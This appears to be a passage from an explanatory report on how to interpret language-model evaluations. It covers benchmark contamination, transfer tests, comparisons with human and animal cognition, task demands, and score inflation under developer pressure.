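| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 | Date of ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 0.37 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 30.2 | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | 62.7 | September 2026 |

The three models are within a point of each other on ARC-AGI-1 but more than 60 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-1 scores would think progress had stopped, but the plateau on that older test came at least partly from a lack of hard items.

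Gemini's drop from 98% to 0.37% has two possible explanations. Its skill may have been narrow, built up by practice on grid puzzles that have been public since 2019. Or the games may require more, since a player has to explore, remember what happened and plan ahead. People can solve all of the games, but the games may still be harder for a model than the grid puzzles. The scoring also rewards players for using few actions, so 0.37% doesn't mean that Gemini could finish only that share of the games. The drop is good evidence that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't guarantee skill in unfamiliar games, but only weak evidence that Gemini couldn't really solve grid puzzles. New grid puzzles of the same difficulty would test that much better.

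The rise to 62.7% is just as hard to interpret. Astra may be much better at working out unfamiliar rules, but its developers could also have trained it on the public games, or on similar ones, in the months after the release. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But Olmo 3 improved as much on unseen MuSR stories as on the ones it had trained on, so practice on public games could also help with unpublished ones. The harness is a less likely explanation, because the 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, not the one in which Astra scored 99.9%.

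Part of the jump may also come from the scoring, which can hide gradual progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about emergent abilities. A model that is slowly getting better at exploring may score close to zero until it can finish levels without wasting too many actions, so some of the improvement may have come before March.

Evaluators could learn more by building a set of games with different controls, layouts and kinds of goal, then running all three models on it in one harness. If Astra still led by a wide margin, practice on ARC-style games would be unlikely to explain the rise.

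## Where comparisons with human learning break down

Transfer, retention and audit tests began as tests of people, and interpreting their results depends on facts about how people learn. A teacher who sees a student solve ten new equations can conclude a lot, because she knows how hard that is to fake and what else such a student can usually do. Some of these facts don't hold for language models. As noted earlier, a model with fixed weights doesn't forget as time passes. Other differences affect what we can conclude from a high score, a low score or a gain on a new task.

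### Memorising is cheap for a model

A person's high score on a large set of questions is good evidence of knowledge, even if the questions are public, because memorising all the answers would be impractical. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,763 law questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. Someone who spent five minutes memorising each answer would need almost 150 hours and would have forgotten many of them by the end, so it would make more sense to study law.

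A model can learn a benchmark's answers during training without anyone intending it. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, training on a question only a few times raised a small model's score. A high score on a large public benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence of knowledge for a model than for a person.

It is also hard to tell how much a model has learned this way. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's wording. This shows that the questions were online, but not that any particular model had trained on them. Their estimate that such exposure adds about 4 points to scores comes from multiplying the reported accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions found online (0.138) and a fixed factor of 0.4, not from measuring the effect. A model that had never seen the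 questions would therefore get the same estimate if its accuracy were the same.

### What one right answer says about the next

An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is usually enough to test people, because they misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

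Let *f*\* be the correct understanding of a concept and *F*ₕ the set of all the ways people might understand it. A set of questions *S* is a good test for people if, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*

Even if no person who misunderstands a concept could answer every question on a test correctly, a model could pass that test without having the concept, because it may misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do.

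Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But after defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were also wrong a little over a quarter of the time at recognising examples, which the paper reports as a 55% failure rate because its scale counts guessing as 100%. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, broke it in its own verse, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme.

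The weak point of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is its assumption that anyone who can define a concept can use it. Plenty of economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality and then misapply it. The study is good evidence that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use in the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, but it is weaker evidence that this sets them apart from people.

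### People's expectations of models

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge where a model will succeed. Survey participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the judgements, and compared its predictions with the real answers of eight models. They scored each prediction as

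*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is people's predicted confidence, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. The researchers then rescaled the total so that perfect foresight scores 1. A larger α suits a more cautious user. These are some of the results, by how sure a user wants to be before relying on the model:

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
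|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models in the first column and lowest in the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference behind this conclusion is tiny. In the last column α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and roughly equals people's average doubt that the model would get them right. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, about 61%. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions, so a gap of one point could easily be luck.

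Llama 2 70B correctly worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after several trades, but failed an almost identical problem. People who had seen it solve the first problem became more confident that it would solve the second.

The study also shows how a more capable model can give worse answers in practice. Suppose model A can answer only arithmetic questions, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After a short trial, a user trusts A with arithmetic and B with all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, A correctly answers all the questions the user gives it, while B correctly answers two thirds.

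Evaluators can use measurements instead of human intuition to predict where a model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and estimates a model's ability on the same scales. A model that reaches only level 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that needs level 4. Across 15 models, this approach predicted success on individual questions better than the methods it was compared with, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

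### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Psychologists have a way to check whether a test works alike in two groups. They write a test-taker's answer to item *i* as

*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the trait the test should measure, λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. The test has measurement invariance if people with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Without this, equal scores in two groups may not mean equal traits.

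Sühr and colleagues use a personality test to show how a score can mislead. If the test includes "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and the second is reverse-scored, a model that answers 4 out of 5 to every statement gets a 4 and a 2, which average 3. In one large sample, people averaged between 2.89 and 3.66 on the five traits of such a test, so the model looks like a typical person even though it only agreed with everything.

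*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes comparing test scores with how models behave in realistic tasks. Sühr and colleagues cite work by Jung and colleagues in which tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans failed this kind of check.

This applies less to tests of ability, because a tendency to agree with statements won't help a model pass a mathematics exam. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI, but an exam can still show how many problems of a certain kind a model solves. It doesn't show that a model that scores as well as a lawyer has the other skills we would expect of a lawyer.

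### Near and far from what?

Whether transfer is near or far depends on what the learner has practised. Psychologists know roughly what a ten-year-old has learned, so they can say that a puzzle about train timetables goes beyond her lessons in addition. A model may have trained on thousands of timetable puzzles, and few people outside the company that made it can check, because developers of leading models rarely publish their training data.

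People can also wrongly assume that two problems are equally close to what a model has learned because both take the same reasoning. Adding in base nine seems similar to adding in base ten, but base nine is rare in ordinary text, and GPT-4 did much worse at it. Sühr and colleagues mention a study by McCoy and colleagues in which models did better when the right answer was a common piece of text.

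So a gain on a task that looks remote to us doesn't necessarily show broad skill, and a failure on one that looks similar doesn't necessarily show memorisation. Spiesberger and colleagues could measure how far tasks were from Olmo 3's training data because that data is public, but for other models evaluators have to estimate the distance. One of the scales that Zhou and colleagues use rates how common or unusual a question is, but this judgement is based on the question rather than the model's training data.

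### Performance and competence

A low score is also ambiguous. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

One of his examples is babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them an object that seems to float without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

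The same approach can confirm that a skill is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but they might just lack the right vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the whole explanation.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A task demand is something a test requires besides the skill it is meant to measure. To test grammar, for example, they compared "Rachelle had bought that chair" with "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked the model which sentence was more correct, and separately checked which one it assigned a higher probability. The second method doesn't require the model to understand a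 question.

Models generally did better with the less demanding method, and the advantage tended to be larger in smaller models. Hu and Frank found this pattern for grammar (p = 0.046) and for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). They also saw the advantage shrink as OLMo 7B trained. But the advantage didn't shrink with size in every model family.

The comparison between choosing an answer and writing one gives weaker evidence than the grammar result. A model that knows nothing can still guess the right option, but it will almost never write the right answer by luck, so guessing alone could make small models look as if they had hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because a guesser would be right half the time with either method.

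Task demands affect comparisons as well as single scores. If a large model beats a small one by 20 points on a grammar test, part of the lead may come from following the instructions better, which is useful but isn't what the test should measure. Similarly, the newer models' lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the models no longer had to choose from a list.

A benchmark can also hide a skill by bundling easy tasks, which Zhou and colleagues call amalgamation. If an item consists of ten additions and counts only when all ten are right, a model that gets 95% of additions right will pass about 60% of the items.

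### When is a failure just a task demand?

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe several disputes of this kind. In one, Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

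Computing time can also affect a model's answers. An experimental model called Huginn repeats its internal calculations before answering. In one example, it had to complete a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars by naming which were too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The harness can have an even larger effect in today's leading models, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

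But evaluators who excuse every failure this way could never conclude that a model lacks a skill. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which models do badly without tools such as Python, whereas people can look back at the alphabet on the page.

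Both explanations fit the drop in scores. As with Nim, researchers can decide between them by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, for instance by numbering the letters. If the models then do as well as they did with the ordinary alphabet, counting was probably the problem.

Firestone gives a convincing example of a failure in image recognition that this kind of scrutiny did not explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine neural networks on simple pictures of shapes. The networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but they did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Blurry vision couldn't explain this, and the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people. These networks are old, so the result isn't evidence about current models.

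### Demanding more than people can do

Evaluators can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability.

Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes to fool a classifier even after the picture was processed by a simulated human retina. Firestone reports that the altered pictures also fooled people, who mistook a cat for a dog when they saw it only briefly. Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that classifiers label as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from a short list of the classifier's labels, they picked the one it had given the pattern more often than expected by chance.

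These studies don't show that people are as easily fooled as classifiers. The first gave people only very brief glimpses, and people can agree with a classifier more often than chance while still disagreeing with it most of the time. For language, Sühr and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues in which small changes in the meaning of test items affected people and models differently. But to learn how much of a model's drop in score is unusual, we have to give people the same altered items, with similar time and instructions. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* for testing people as rigorously as models in such comparisons.

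Requiring a model to solve problems the way people do is also unfair. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model could add numbers by a method no person would use. If that method works for any numbers, the model can add. A table of memorised sums would not be enough, because it would fail on new sums. By this standard, an unfamiliar method is a shortcut only if it stops working outside the benchmark.

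### What animal researchers do differently

Comparative psychologists study minds that differ from ours and can't describe their own thinking, so they try to rule out every other explanation for a success. In a common test of spatial memory, a rat looks for food in a maze with eight arms. A rat that remembers where it has been won't go down the same arm twice. But a rat could also avoid repeats by smelling which arms still contain food, or by always taking the next arm to the left. Researchers can control for the first by masking the smell and for the second by closing some arms at random.

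*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to AI. It introduced a virtual arena with walls, ramps, boxes and food, along with 300 tests based on animal research. Animal experiments assume that the animal can move around and wants the food. An AI agent may not even know how to push a box, so the environment also included a playground where agents could learn such basics before the tests.

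The same precaution would help with language models. Before testing whether an agent can repair software, evaluators can check that it can open, edit and save a file in the harness. If it can't, its failure to repair anything is weak evidence about its programming ability.

Beyret and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of training an agent on many mazes and testing it on new ones of the same type. Animal researchers usually want to know what an animal does the first time it sees a type of maze, and would treat training on similar mazes as a flaw in the experiment. In the competition that used the arena, entrants could train their agents however they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret until the end.

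Keeping a test secret gives less protection with language models than with animals, because a model may have trained on descriptions of the classic animal experiments and their solutions. Secrecy prevents the model from memorising the exact test, but the model may still know that type of test.

### Where the comparison holds

The comparison works much better for AI developers and schools. Both are groups of people under pressure to raise a score, and they can raise it without improving the wider skill. Schools can spend more time on the topics a test covers, and developers can collect training data that resemble a benchmark. A school can hold weak students back so they don't lower a grade's average, much as a developer can test many variants of a model and publish only the best. Reddy M and Karmakar say that leaderboards reward high scores more than openness about methods, and that some developers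 deliberately train on test questions, though they don't measure how common this is.

The formula for score inflation in schools also applies to models, because it assumes nothing about how the learner works.

However, AI developers can choose which benchmarks to report, while a school usually has to give the test its district or state chooses. Within months of a new audit, developers can also train their next model on tasks like those in the audit.

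Pressure to raise a score doesn't prove that a particular score is inflated. Some of the gains in Texas were real, and Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage on the benchmarks that AI companies publicise, although their test could have missed a moderate one.
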